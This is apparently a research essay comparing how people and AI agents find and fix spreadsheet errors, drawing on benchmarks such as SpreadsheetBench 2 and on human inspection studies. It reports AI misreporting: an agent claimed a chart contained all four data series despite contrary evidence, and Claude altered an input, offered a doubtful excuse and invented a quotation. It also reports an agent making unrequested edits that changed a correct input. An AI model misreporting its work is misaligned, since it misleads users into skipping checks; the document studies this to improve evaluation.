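Panko also draws on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, although the right answer is five. When people think fast, they don't notice that they have solved an easier problem, so the wrong answer feels as certain as a right one.

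This account explains why confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but the inspection experiments did not test it directly. If it is correct, people should become less confident when they see a full record of their errors. Panko reports that programmers who keep such records are typically shocked by the results.

The account also suggests why the person who builds a spreadsheet should not be its only reviewer. Someone who wrongly believes that the contractor's 30% is a share of the price will check the bid formula against that belief and find it correct. A second reviewer may make the same mistake, but may also read the 30% correctly.

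### Whether trained reviewers would do better

Powell and colleagues think the results of these experiments may have limited implications because most participants were untrained. They also consider laboratory spreadsheets artificial, and recommend experiments in which business analysts inspect spreadsheets used in real work.

*Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008) found that professionals corrected significantly more planted errors than students did and finished sooner. The professionals were better at correcting formula errors and broken rules. They corrected 17% of the clerical and immaterial errors, compared with 11% for the students, a difference that chance could explain. Studies that used only students may therefore underestimate what professionals can do.

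But experience does not guarantee a high detection rate. Anderson's experienced participants found 37% of the errors, while the undergraduates in Panko's experiment found 63%. This suggests that the choice of errors can affect the detection rate more than the choice of reviewers. It does not show that experience makes people worse at reviewing, because the two groups inspected different spreadsheets.

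Evidence is mixed on whether preparation helps reviewers find errors. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001) found that detection depended on the error's type and prominence and on the reviewer's earlier practice. According to Powell and colleagues, practice helped more with logic errors and omissions than with mechanical errors. Purser and Chadwick gave professionals and students a classification of errors before a second search. Participants then found more qualitative errors but fewer quantitative ones. Knowing the categories may have drawn their attention to poor practice and away from wrong numbers.

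Reviewers found 56% of the errors that students had made by accident, so low detection rates are not solely due to researchers planting unusual errors. However, the spreadsheets were small, had a single correct solution and came from a classroom exercise, so the result does not show how well analysts would review a large working file.

Such an experiment is difficult because, as in a field audit, there is no answer key. If researchers planted more errors, they could calculate a detection rate for those, but they would also have to check every other cell participants reported, to separate false positives from real errors nobody knew about.

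Software companies have more experience with trained reviewers. Their inspection teams have three to eight members, who start with a line-by-line explanation of the code and then each inspect it alone for about an hour at a time. Panko reports that such teams typically find 60% to 80% of the errors in a section of code. If spreadsheets are similar, a trained and prepared team would find more errors than one untrained person, but even a good team would miss at least a fifth.

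## How many errors AI reviewers find

Researchers test AI models as reviewers much as they test people, by planting errors in a spreadsheet and counting how many the model reports. Ribes, Szende and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 this way in *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, presented in November 2026. The model found about 80% of the errors when each workbook contained only one. People working alone found no more than 67% in the inspection experiments, although their spreadsheets and errors were different. The model did much worse when one workbook contained all the errors.

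### Small spreadsheets in 2025

An earlier test, the FLARE benchmark described in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025), used a much simpler file. Thorne gave 20 AI models a computer chip factory's profit and loss account with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, the median model found nine, and GPT-4o mini found two. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

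The more advanced models generally noticed wrong formulas, but many models missed a unit price entered as 50 instead of 500. Panko estimated that people do the opposite, detecting most slips but only about half of wrong formulas. The 12 errors also included misspelled headings such as "Decemeber", which rarely affect a calculation. Thorne's results do not include false positives.

Thorne's second review task was shorter but much harder. Its formulas sort three lengths and test whether they can form a triangle. They contain four planted errors, such as OR in place of AND. Models earned one point for detecting each error and another for correcting it. Meta AI scored highest, with 3 out of 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 1, although it had found every error in the chip factory task.

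Several models earned their only point by correcting an error they had not detected. They rewrote the formula for the longest side with different functions, which happened to remove the mistake. A test that examined only the corrected formulas would have credited these models with finding an error they never reported.

### A large model with 72 planted errors

Ribes and colleagues started with a real spreadsheet that estimates the cost-effectiveness of a cancer treatment. It has 24 worksheets and about 91,000 formula cells. They made 72 versions with one planted error each and another version with all 72 errors. The errors included wrong references, hard-coded numbers, faulty calculations and mistakes in copied values or units. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each workbook in three separate rounds, with a plain prompt and no extra tools.

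| Workbooks | Errors found in at least two of three rounds | Errors found in at least one round |
|---|---|---|
| One error in each | 58 of 72 (81%) | 64 of 72 (89%) |
| All 72 errors in one | 33 of 72 (46%) | 51 of 72 (71%) |

The model may have done worse on the dense workbook because it stopped looking after listing a certain number of problems, or because some errors obscured others. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

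It is also unclear which version is closer to ordinary work. For every 1,000 formulas, the Tuck audit found about one mistake that produced a wrong result. At that rate, a workbook of this size would contain about 90 such mistakes, so the dense version seems more realistic. But a professionally checked health model may have far fewer errors than the workbooks in that audit.

The reviews flagged a median of eight cells each. If only one of the eight held the planted error, a person would have to examine seven others as well. Some of those seven might have real weaknesses, since the original spreadsheet came from real use. In the dense workbook, the model produced only seven false positives.

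In the workbooks with one error each, the model missed 14 errors in at least two of the three rounds. In every case, the cell contained a valid formula that returned a believable number. Some of these values could be recognized as wrong only by checking a source document, and some had a wrong label or unit that nothing else in the file contradicted. Others had no similar cells nearby or came from a wrong reference. The model did best on faulty calculations, broken formulas and hard-coding, which leave more evidence in the file.

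Ribes and colleagues conclude that human quality control remains essential. The errors the model missed support a narrower conclusion, that a person or a tool must compare the workbook with its sources. No people reviewed the same workbooks, and a person with only the file could not have checked a value against its source either. Ribes and colleagues expect that giving the model the source documents would help, but they did not test this.

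### Finding an error and repairing it

The 100 debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* require an agent to find and repair errors, not just list them. The workbooks average 21 worksheets, and the average task requires changes to 657 cells. According to the benchmark's description, the instructions do not reveal the type or location of the errors. One instruction is to "audit and fix this file thoroughly", with a list of common problems the file might have.

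On the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 fully repaired 12 of the 100 workbooks, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 10 and GPT-5.2 repaired 8. The other five models repaired between 3 and 7. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing. The next table gives this percentage for each of the ten error types.

| Error type | What is wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
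|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect sign | A plus should be a minus, or the reverse | 86.6% | 20.3% |
| Incorrect INDEX-MATCH | A lookup formula searches or returns the wrong range | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Relative or absolute references | Dollar signs are missing or misplaced | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Inconsistent colour | A cell's colour does not match its contents | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| Unit mismatch | A formula combines incompatible units | 45.0% | 31.9% |
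| Cross-sheet references | A link to another worksheet is wrong or missing | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| Double counting | A total includes the same value more than once | 40.3% | 56.6% |
| Embedded hard-codes | A formula contains a typed number | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| Incorrect average | An average covers the wrong range | 27.3% | 37.7% |
| Error codes | A formula displays a code such as #REF! | 18.4% | 22.3% |

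Chance could explain many of the differences, because there are only 100 tasks spread over ten types. The percentages are shares of cells repaired, so they are not comparable with detection rates.

Agents score lowest on the errors that are easiest to see. In one example, the error code #REF!, which marks a reference to a cell that no longer exists, fills most of a table of an investor's expected returns. The code spreads to every formula that depends on the broken one, so the agent has to trace it to its origin and work out what the lost reference was. If the agent fails, all the dependent cells remain wrong.

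An agent can also find a hidden error and then leave it in place. In a spreadsheet model of the car repair company Monro, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified three cases of double counting. It repaired two but left the third because it had grouped that one with patterns that might have been intentional. Two lines of the balance sheet still drew on the same cells, so one liability appeared twice. A test of detection alone would have given the agent three out of three, but it failed the task with a cell score of 90%.

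An agent's repairs can also introduce errors. In a spreadsheet model of the software company Atlassian, the agent had to correct font colours, which distinguish typed inputs from calculations and links. It changed formulas instead, and in one cell that needed only a blue font, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3. *SpreadsheetBench 2* treats these edits as outside the scope of the instruction, which suggests that this instruction did name the type of error. But changing a correct input would be harmful whatever the instruction said.

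An agent can find most of the errors in each spreadsheet and still fully repair few spreadsheets. If it has an 80% chance of finding and repairing each of five independent errors, it will repair all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

A test can score each stage of a review separately to show where the review fails. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 150 financial statements that each contained one planted error. GPT-4 recognised that every statement was wrong, named the type of error in 90% of cases and located the wrong entry in 74%. It completed the whole audit, which also required citing the right accounting standard and correcting the table, in only 4%. That final score alone would not have shown that the model usually found the error. GPT-4 is long out of date, and GPT models had planted the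 errors, which may have made them easier to notice.

### False alarms in financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms as well as missed errors. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, released in August 2026, contains 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. These include general errors, such as the date 30 February; errors of financial knowledge, such as misused terms; and reasoning errors, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a table.

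GPT-4o scored highest overall among the models in the main test. The next table compares it with two second-year finance students, who reviewed a random sample of 100 documents.

| Kind of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: reports that were right | Students: errors found | Students: reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
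| Reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every kind than the students did, but it also raised many more false alarms. For every 100 reasoning errors in the documents, GPT-4o would find 57 and make about 144 wrong reports, while the students would find 44 and make about eight wrong reports. He et al. combine the two rates into a single score, on which the students get 64% and GPT-4o gets 48%. A company that can check reports cheaply but would lose a lot of money from a missed error might still prefer GPT-4o.

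The comparison understates GPT-4o's ability to find errors in one way and may overstate it in another. A reported error counted as correct only if the model also named its type correctly, so GPT-4o received no credit when it noticed that "square meters per day" was wrong for an amount of waste but called it a format error instead of a unit error. GPT-4o had also generated the planted errors and helped to screen them before experts checked them, so the benchmark may favour errors that it can recognise.

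He et al. ran GPT-4o in May 2025, and newer models may raise fewer false alarms. On a small set of English documents, GPT-5 found 50% of the errors, and 57% of the errors it reported were real.

### Whether a second run is a second reviewer

Running the same model again costs little, but it helps only if the second run finds errors the first missed. In the health-economic workbooks with one error each, 59 of the 72 errors were either found in all three rounds or missed in all three. Together with the totals above, this means Claude Opus 4.8 found 51 errors every time, seven twice, six once and eight never. The table compares the average result of pooling rounds with what independent reviewers would find if every error were equally hard to find.

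| Rounds pooled | Errors found of 72 | Expected if rounds were independent and errors equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 71.4 |

Three independent reviewers, each with an 80% chance of finding each error, would together miss about half an error on average, but the three rounds missed eight. Human reviewers also miss more than this calculation predicts when some errors are much harder to find than others, so the result does not prove that the model's runs are less independent than two colleagues would be. But it does mean that three runs should not count as three such reviewers.

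Repeated runs were more useful on the dense workbook, where 18 of the 51 errors were each found in only one run. A majority vote would discard all 18. Voting is useful when false alarms are a serious problem, because it tends to remove mistaken reports that appear in only one run. Pooling the reports and checking each one is better when the aim is to miss as few errors as possible.

Adding a different model as a second reviewer might catch more of the remaining errors than running the same model again. In the debugging tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than GPT-5.2 on wrong signs, while GPT-5.2 did better on double counting. But the scores by type do not show whether the two models repaired different errors within each type.

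*SpreadsheetBench 2* tests this more directly by using three AI models as judges for its chart tasks. On 806 decisions, the models agreed with human experts 90.9%, 91.2% and 93.2% of the time, and their majority vote agreed 94.5% of the time. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the vote would have disagreed with the experts on about 1.9% of decisions instead of 5.5%. The models therefore seem to have made many of the same mistakes, although some of the disagreements could be mistakes by the experts.

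Different models can also all miss the same errors. In Thorne's triangle task, the reports of all the models combined identified only one of the four errors. No model reported that the formulas for the shortest and middle sides returned the wrong variables.

For errors that only an outside source can expose, a copy of that source would probably help more than another reviewer.

### What agents report about their own work

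An agent that builds or edits a file also has to judge whether its own work is finished. In its browser tests, Artificial Analysis prompted agents to stop once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported at the end that the work was done and named no limitation.

Most of these reports were probably honest mistakes. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misread on-screen values caused 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. An agent that misreads 185 as 135 has no sign of a problem to report. Retrying often did not help. For four models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

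Other reports contradict evidence the agent already had. In one *SpreadsheetBench 2* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to chart quarterly sales. None of its three checks confirmed that all the data was in the chart, and one search found no chart data at all. It then said that the file confirmed "all 4 series are present". The chart met only 3 of 23 criteria. A false claim like this can do more harm than an unnoticed mistake, because it may persuade the user to skip a check.

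A test should therefore record what an agent claims as well as what it did. Suppose two agents each complete 100 workbooks and get 20 wrong. The first reports that all 100 are correct, so the user has to check all of them or accept 20 wrong ones. The second is equally accurate but much more useful, because it expresses doubt about 15 of the wrong workbooks and five of the right ones. If the user checks those 20 and corrects the errors, only five wrong workbooks remain.

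The same applies to errors that an agent finds but does not repair. If the agent working on Monro's accounts had told the user about the third case of double counting, someone could have decided whether to correct it. The agent's score on *SpreadsheetBench 2* would have been the same with or without the warning.

To judge an agent's claim that it checked its work, a tester needs the agent's final message, the log of its actions and the finished file. If the agent says it checked every formula, the tester can use the log to see whether it opened the worksheets that contain them. These claims need testing because poor checking is a common cause of failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Among the attempts that had really failed, problems with planning and with verifying results were more common than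 problems with carrying out actions.

The grader can also be wrong when it fails work that the agent reported as successful. Qian found that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in seven the task was broken. Testers should check a sample of failed attempts by hand before they count an agent's report of success as false.

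## Comparing agents with people

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% of the financial models in *SpreadsheetBench 2* entirely right. The benchmark has no human score to show whether an analyst given the same files would have done better or worse. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends human performance as one way to judge whether a score such as 10% is strong or poor. It adds that the human figures must be statistically robust.

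### What a human baseline has to specify

A human baseline is the measured performance of stated people on the same task as the agent, under stated conditions. For spreadsheet work, a tester has to fix and report at least the following:

- People: how many took part, what training and experience they had, and how the tester recruited them.
- Time: the limit, and how long they actually took.
- Tools: whether they could use the web, checking software or an AI model.
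- Incentives: what they gained from being accurate or fast. A student loses nothing by a wrong bid, but a contractor may have to build the wall at that price.
- Stage of the work: whether the result is a first draft, a draft its builder has checked, a file that someone else has reviewed, or the work of a team.
- Task and grading: whether people and agent had the same instructions, files and scoring rule.

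Much of this list also appears in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI models' results on tests related to chemical and biological risks. Under this standard, developers who compare a model with people should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

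Few benchmark papers give this much detail, at least in one field that researchers have checked. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, another 28 reported a score but not the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much the conditions matter, using 960 questions and 153 participants. People answered 67% correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people under the first conditions and only six under the second. The questions were not office tasks, but the experiments on building spreadsheets show an even larger effect.

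### One agent and five baselines

Suppose an agent builds the income projection from Panko and Halverson's experiments many times, and 40% of its spreadsheets contain an error. The table compares that rate with five human baselines.

| Who did the work | Spreadsheets with errors | Agent with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One undergraduate alone | 86% (measured) | Better |
| One practised person alone, with half the undergraduate's error rate | 62% (calculated) | Better |
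| One undergraduate, then one reviewer | 58% (calculated) | Better |
| One undergraduate, then three reviewers | 28% (calculated) | Worse |
| Three undergraduates building together | 27% (measured) | Worse |

The calculated figures start from the 4.6% cell error rate of undergraduates working alone and the 42 cells of the model solution in the first income experiment. The compounding formula then gives 86%, which matches the measured share. For one reviewer, the table uses the 56% of accidental errors that students found in similar projections:

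1 − (1 − 0.046 × 0.44)⁴² = 0.58

For three reviewers, it uses the 83% of errors that groups of three found in a different spreadsheet. Both calculations assume that reviewers are as likely to find one error as another and that nobody introduces new errors while correcting the old ones.

A self-check would probably change the first row very little, since few participants in Teo and Tan's experiment corrected any errors when they went back to their formulas. "A team" is also too vague without a team size. In the first income experiment, groups of four made errors in 64% of their spreadsheets, so the agent would have done better than those groups but worse than the later teams of three.

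The right comparison depends on what the agent would replace. A company whose analysts send out unreviewed files should look at the rows for people working alone, while one that reviews everything should compare the agent's work with people's work after both have been reviewed. If a reviewer also found 56% of this agent's errors, about 20% of its spreadsheets would still contain an error, compared with 58% for the undergraduate. This assumes reviewers find an agent's errors as easily as a person's, which a tester would have to measure.

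### What experience changes

The halved error rate in the table comes from general research on human error. Panko reproduces estimates by Swain and Guttman, who counted people as novices during their first six months on a task. The multipliers below apply to a person's normal error rate.

| Conditions | Kind of task | Practised | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum stress | Step by step | 1 | 1 |
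| Optimum stress | Diagnosis and decisions | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately high stress | Step by step | 2 | 4 |
| Moderately high stress | Diagnosis and decisions | 5 | 10 |

Novices never make more than twice as many errors as practised people under the same conditions. Panko cites five other studies, published between 1975 and 1993, in which a ratio of about two to one was common. His explanation is that error rates fall at first but soon reach a floor, while other aspects of performance, such as speed, can keep improving.

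Stress has a larger effect than experience in these estimates. On a task that needs diagnosis and decisions, a practised person under moderately high stress makes 2.5 times as many errors as a novice under the best conditions. Describing a baseline only as "experts" therefore omits their stress level, which may matter more than their expertise. The estimates do not come from spreadsheet work, so the 62% in the table is a rough guide.

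Experience seems to help even less with finding errors. In Galletta's 1993 experiment, spreadsheet experience made people faster but did not help them find more errors. Accounting knowledge did help them find accounting errors. The professionals who outperformed students in a later experiment may also have known more about the subject. Testers should record both spreadsheet experience and subject knowledge, and they should measure time as well as accuracy because the main benefit of spreadsheet experience in Galletta's experiment was speed.

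### The Wall task from 2023 to 2026

Researchers have given the Wall task to both people and AI models, so the two can be compared directly. In the first experiment, 38% of the students' spreadsheets were wrong.

In 2023, *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* tested GPT-4 on a version of the bidding task with Welsh granite at £5 per cubic foot, brick at £4 and wages of £5 an hour. The correct bid for granite is £1,934.40. ChatGPT wrote one formula that multiplied the cost of the stone by the number of workers and days instead of adding the cost of labour. The formula also left out the hours and the hourly wage, and gave £11,232. After the prompt explained how to calculate wages, ChatGPT wrote a correct formula for them, but its formula for the whole bid still multiplied labour by materials, which gives £449,280.

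Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili published the next test, *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, in April 2026. They had run it in 2025 on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by the time of publication, using Excel AI, a customised version of ChatGPT. They asked for a model with formulas, but the tool gave the right bids as plain numbers. It then offered to make the file dynamic, and when they accepted, it produced a correct and reusable workbook.

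In another run, they gave the tool only the problem. It again produced the right bids as plain numbers, but this time the dynamic version was a damaged file with some formulas right, some wrong and some missing. Excel AI's grade therefore depends on which file counts as its answer. Graders in the first Wall experiment looked for errors that changed the bids, so they would probably have passed both files without formulas. Grossman and colleagues would fail both because nobody can reuse them with new inputs.

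In spring 2026, Grossman and Hsu gave the task to Claude for Excel, and the Opus 4.7 model built a correct workbook with formulas. Claude also built working models for four other problems. The largest was a teaching case about an electricity company, Buckeye Power & Light, with 1,420 words and about 100 data values. Claude modeled it in minutes, while Grossman had needed half a day and students need hours or sometimes days.

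This is a great improvement on 2023, but it does not give an error rate to compare with the students' 38%. A single correct wall workbook is weak evidence, because 62% of the students also produced one. An agent that failed as often as the students would still have a 5.7% chance of six correct runs in a row (0.62⁶) and a 3.5% chance of seven. A tester would therefore need about seven correct runs to rule out the students' error rate with reasonable confidence, and many more to show that the agent almost never fails. The four other problems strengthen the case for Claude, since at least one of them is much harder than the wall.

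Claude may also have seen the Wall task in training. The 2023 paper assumed that ChatGPT had not, although researchers had been using the task since 1996. The 2023 test changed the prices and wages, so a model could not recite a remembered answer, but it could still reuse a remembered method. A new problem is a better test, and Claude also solved one that Grossman had never given to students, which had 19 data values. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain all of Claude's success, although one new exercise is weak evidence.

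The Wall task will be less useful for testing later models because both 2026 papers print it with a full solution. Testing people with it has the same problem, since Grossman and colleagues use it on the first day of their spreadsheet course, and anyone who has taken that course would make a poor baseline.

### An altered input and a doubtful explanation

In the Buckeye case, Claude changed one of the input values. The best result it could then calculate differed from the correct one only in the sixth significant digit, which would be tens of dollars in a total of several million. That does not affect the business decision, but a user cannot be sure that the next altered value will be as harmless.

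When Grossman and Hsu asked about the change, Claude replied that it had made the optimisation more numerically stable. Grossman, an expert in optimisation, did not believe this. He and Hsu suspect that Claude made up both the value and the excuse, but proving it would have required a separate investigation. They had better evidence in another case, where Claude supported a statement about one of Anthropic's models with a quotation it attributed to a technology website. They could not find the quotation there, and when they asked for the source, Claude admitted that it had invented it.

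People also alter inputs by accident, and a fair comparison has to treat their changes and an agent's alike. Claude solved four of the five problems if any changed input counts as an error, and all five if only changes that could affect a decision count. Inspectors of a spreadsheet built by a person can learn a lot by questioning the developer, as Hicks's team did at NYNEX. An agent's answers can also sound convincing, and Grossman and Hsu note that someone without expertise in optimisation might have accepted Claude's explanation. A reviewer should compare the inputs with the original problem before asking the agent anything.

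### When a person and an agent work together

Many users will not leave an agent to work alone. In *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in) for Building Health Economic Models*, presented in November 2026, Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues had Claude rebuild four published models of the cost-effectiveness of treatments. Claude extracted more than 90% of the inputs correctly, but some of its errors were critical, such as wrong survival parameters. Accuracy was at most 66% for one of the main results, the extra years of healthy life that a treatment provides. Improving the models took about six complex prompts, and the whole process took an experienced modeller four to eight hours.

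Gupta and colleagues conclude that Claude could greatly shorten this work. But they don't report how long a modeller would take to build the same models by hand, so the size of the saving is unknown. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign modellers to work with or without Claude.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The solutions they describe include standard sets of tasks and test systems with recorded versions. Recording versions matters because these products change quickly. Excel AI changed during the three months in which Grossman and colleagues tested it, and Anthropic removed its smallest model from Claude for Excel during Grossman and Hsu's experiments.

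### Human scores on spreadsheet benchmarks

The first SpreadsheetBench, published in 2024, has a human baseline. Its 912 instructions come from questions on Excel forums, and most have three versions of the file with different data. Four Excel experts attempted 50 of the instructions. They had to write formulas or macros that worked on every version of the file, instead of typing in the answers. They got 62% of the instructions right on every version, or 71% with partial credit for each version they got right. On all 912 instructions, GPT-4o scored 15% and 18% by the same two measures.

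GPT-4o and the experts worked under different conditions. In its main test, GPT-4o was given only the first few rows of each spreadsheet and one attempt. The experts finished within a day, but the paper does not state how they divided the work. In an eight-hour day, they would have had about 38 minutes per instruction if they shared the 50, and less than ten minutes if each attempted them all. With only 50 instructions, the 62% also has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

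Agents reached this range in late 2025. *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025), an announcement by the spreadsheet-agent maker Shortcut, puts the best score in December 2025 at 68.9%, up from 20% a year earlier. In October, Shortcut had listed its own agent first with 59.25%, just ahead of Microsoft's Copilot with 57.2%. The experts scored 62% under one scoring rule and 71% under the other, so whether the best agent beat them depends on the rule. Under either rule, the difference is too small to mean much with so few human attempts.

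Scores have since risen much further, but on different tasks. Shortcut and the benchmark's creators selected 400 tasks that a program can grade reliably. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports that in 2026 the company's product, running on Claude Opus 4.7, got 370 of them (92.5%) right on the first attempt. Agents like this one would probably beat the four experts under the 2024 conditions, but the margin is unknown because removing unclear tasks would probably have raised the experts' score too.

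### People also write the reference solutions

GPT for Work examined its 30 failures and judged 19 of them to be defensible answers that did not match the reference file. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product. If it is right, most of the failures reflect problems with the reference or the instruction, and the agent made a real error in only 11 of the 400 tasks (2.75%). Flawed references hardly affect the ranking of agents when the best one fails two-thirds of the tasks, but they can determine the ranking once agents fail fewer than one in ten.

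For the first SpreadsheetBench, 20 annotators took a solution from each forum discussion and applied it to the file. They then changed the data, focusing on awkward cases such as empty cells that should contain zeros, and applied the solution again. Two validators and two of the researchers checked the results. If the forum's solution failed in a case its author hadn't considered, and none of the checkers noticed, an agent that handled the case correctly would be marked wrong.

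*Back to the Future* (2026) relies even more on users' work. Its method removes formulas, charts and other items from real spreadsheets, including files from the energy company Enron, and generates an instruction to put them back. The user's original file is the reference solution. The tasks are realistic, but any mistake the user made can become part of the reference solution, and an agent that corrected it could lose credit. Few of the removed formulas would be wrong at the rate in the Tuck audit, about one mistake per 1,000 formulas.

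*SpreadsheetBench 2* has a stronger check. Its team of 20 finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours building the tasks. Two reviewers with more than three years of experience solved each task without seeing the reference. They also inspected the starting file and the reference for unintended errors. The reviewers accepted 225 of the 321 published tasks in the first round, 80 in the second and 16 in the third. A senior expert settled any disagreements.

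Solving a task independently is a better check than reading a finished solution, because an error in the reference solution remains only if the reviewers repeat it or fail to recognise it. Reviewers with similar training may do either. The disputed debt-to-equity ratio for Procter & Gamble passed this process. The risk may be greater in a smaller team. Four experts spent about 2,095 hours developing the tasks, criteria and grading system of *MBABench-2.0*, so an assumption they all shared could affect many of its 101 tasks.

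*SpreadsheetBench 2* also came close to producing a human baseline. Two reviewers attempted each of about 400 initial tasks without seeing the answer, making roughly 800 attempts in total, but the paper does not report how well they did. The team repaired 30% of the tasks, but this figure cannot serve as a human error rate because a repair could result from an unclear instruction or a faulty reference as well as from a reviewer's mistake. The paper also gives a "reviewer consistency" of more than 90% without defining it, and it reports no solving times.

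Designers who use this kind of validation could get a human baseline with little extra work. They would need to save each reviewer's first solution and the time it took, then record whether each mismatch came from the reviewer, the reference or the instruction. After correcting the references, they could grade those first solutions by the same rule as the agent's. They should include attempts at tasks they later dropped for being too hard, since leaving those out would overstate how well people perform.

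## A worked design for testing an agent on spreadsheet work

Suppose a company wants to know how well an agent would update its quarterly forecasts and how many of the agent's errors a reviewer would find. The illustrative test described here would measure both, but nobody has run it. Some of its design choices rest on evidence and others on judgement.

### The task

One workbook in the test belongs to the contractor from the wall problem, whose firm now builds 50 lava rock walls a quarter at a fixed price of $1,684.80 each. The workbook forecasts the next ten quarters on three linked worksheets. Sales calculates revenue, Costs calculates the cost of materials and labour, and Cash uses both to calculate the bank balance.

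At the end of a quarter, the agent receives the workbook and a memo with instructions for updating it. The agent must remove the finished quarter, add a new tenth one and enter the actual bank balance. It must also raise the hourly wage from 10 to 12 dollars starting in the third quarter, allow for customers who now pay one quarter late, and report the total profit, the lowest bank balance and the closing bank balance. The workbook has about 100 root formulas. The agent has to write or change 30 of them, ten on each worksheet, and copying them across the quarters fills about 300 cells.

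The remaining 59 workbooks come from other organisations. Every update includes adding rows or columns beside a range, because at least half of the Google Sheets users in *Kale* got a wrong result after doing this. In six workbooks, the memo leaves out a figure the agent needs. The agent should say that the figure is missing, so these workbooks show whether it invents one.

| Choice | Setting | Basis |
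|---|---|---|
| Workbooks | 60, each from a different organisation | Evidence for the variety, judgement for the number |
| Operations | Every update adds rows or columns | Evidence that people often get this wrong |
| Checkpoints | One for each worksheet | Evidence that models can do the same steps worse in a longer task |
| Final figures | Three, chosen before any agent runs | Evidence that counting errors does not show their size; judgement for the number |
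| Runs | Three per workbook | Judgement |
| Human group | 30 analysts with two hours per workbook | Published advice for the number of people, judgement for the time |
| Review files | 20 clean, 20 with seeded errors, 20 with the agent's own errors | Evidence for the mixture, judgement for the numbers |

### What to record and score

The harness saves a copy of the workbook after every change. The tester scores each worksheet as it stood when the agent moved on to the next one, and again at the end. If a worksheet was wrong when the agent moved on but right at the end, the agent corrected itself. To trace an error in Costs, the tester can paste the agent's Costs worksheet into the reference workbook. If the costs are then correct, the error came from Sales.

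For 20 of the workbooks, the agent also does the Sales worksheet on its own in separate runs. The models in Zhao's experiments did worse on the first steps of a task when the task was longer. If the agent likewise does worse on Sales when the other worksheets follow, the company can't use results from short tasks to predict how the agent will handle a whole forecast.

For each error, the tester can record the cells affected, how many there are, the type of error and how the tester found it, as in the Tuck group's *Auditing Protocol 8.1* (2006). The protocol uses the group's six error types plus syntax errors. The missing dollar signs in the wall workbook seemed to fit several types, but the protocol counts a wrong reference as a copy/paste error if it clearly comes from misusing relative and absolute addresses. A test of agents needs three more types: an unrequested change, a source that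 does not exist and a closing message that misreports the work. The tester should also widen the protocol's definition of omission, which covers only blank input cells, to include anything the memo required that the agent left out.

Suppose the agent removes the finished quarter from the contractor's workbook and adds the new one, but its formula for total labour still covers only nine quarters. The omitted labour costs $34,560 (50 walls × 48 hours × $12 × 1.2), so the agent reports a total profit of $182,880. The correct total is $148,320, with $19,440 in each of the first two quarters and $13,680 in each of the other eight.

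| Score | How the tester calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Root formulas | Wrong root formulas as a share of the 30 required | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Final figures | All three must be right | 2 of 3, so the workbook fails |
| Size of error | Difference from the correct figure | $34,560, or 23% of total profit |
| Unrequested changes | Changes the memo did not call for | None |

The mistake looks minor in the root formula score, but the error is large enough that it could mislead the owner badly. To expose hard-coding, the tester should also change the wage and the price of stone in the finished workbook and check the three figures again.

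One objection to strict scoring is that it hides useful partial work. With pass-or-fail scoring, this workbook gets the same score as an empty one, although someone who notices the mistake could correct it in a minute. On *Back to the Future*, the benchmark that removes formulas and charts from real workbooks, Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it wrote Excel macros, restoring 34% of the workbooks perfectly but averaging 54% with partial credit.

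Partial credit can also mislead, since an agent that returned the input file unchanged would score about 50 out of 100 on *MBABench-2.0*. *Back to the Future* avoids this by grading only what differs from the starting file, but this means its grader cannot detect damage to existing content. The forecast test therefore needs separate scores for the 30 required formulas and for everything the agent should have left alone.

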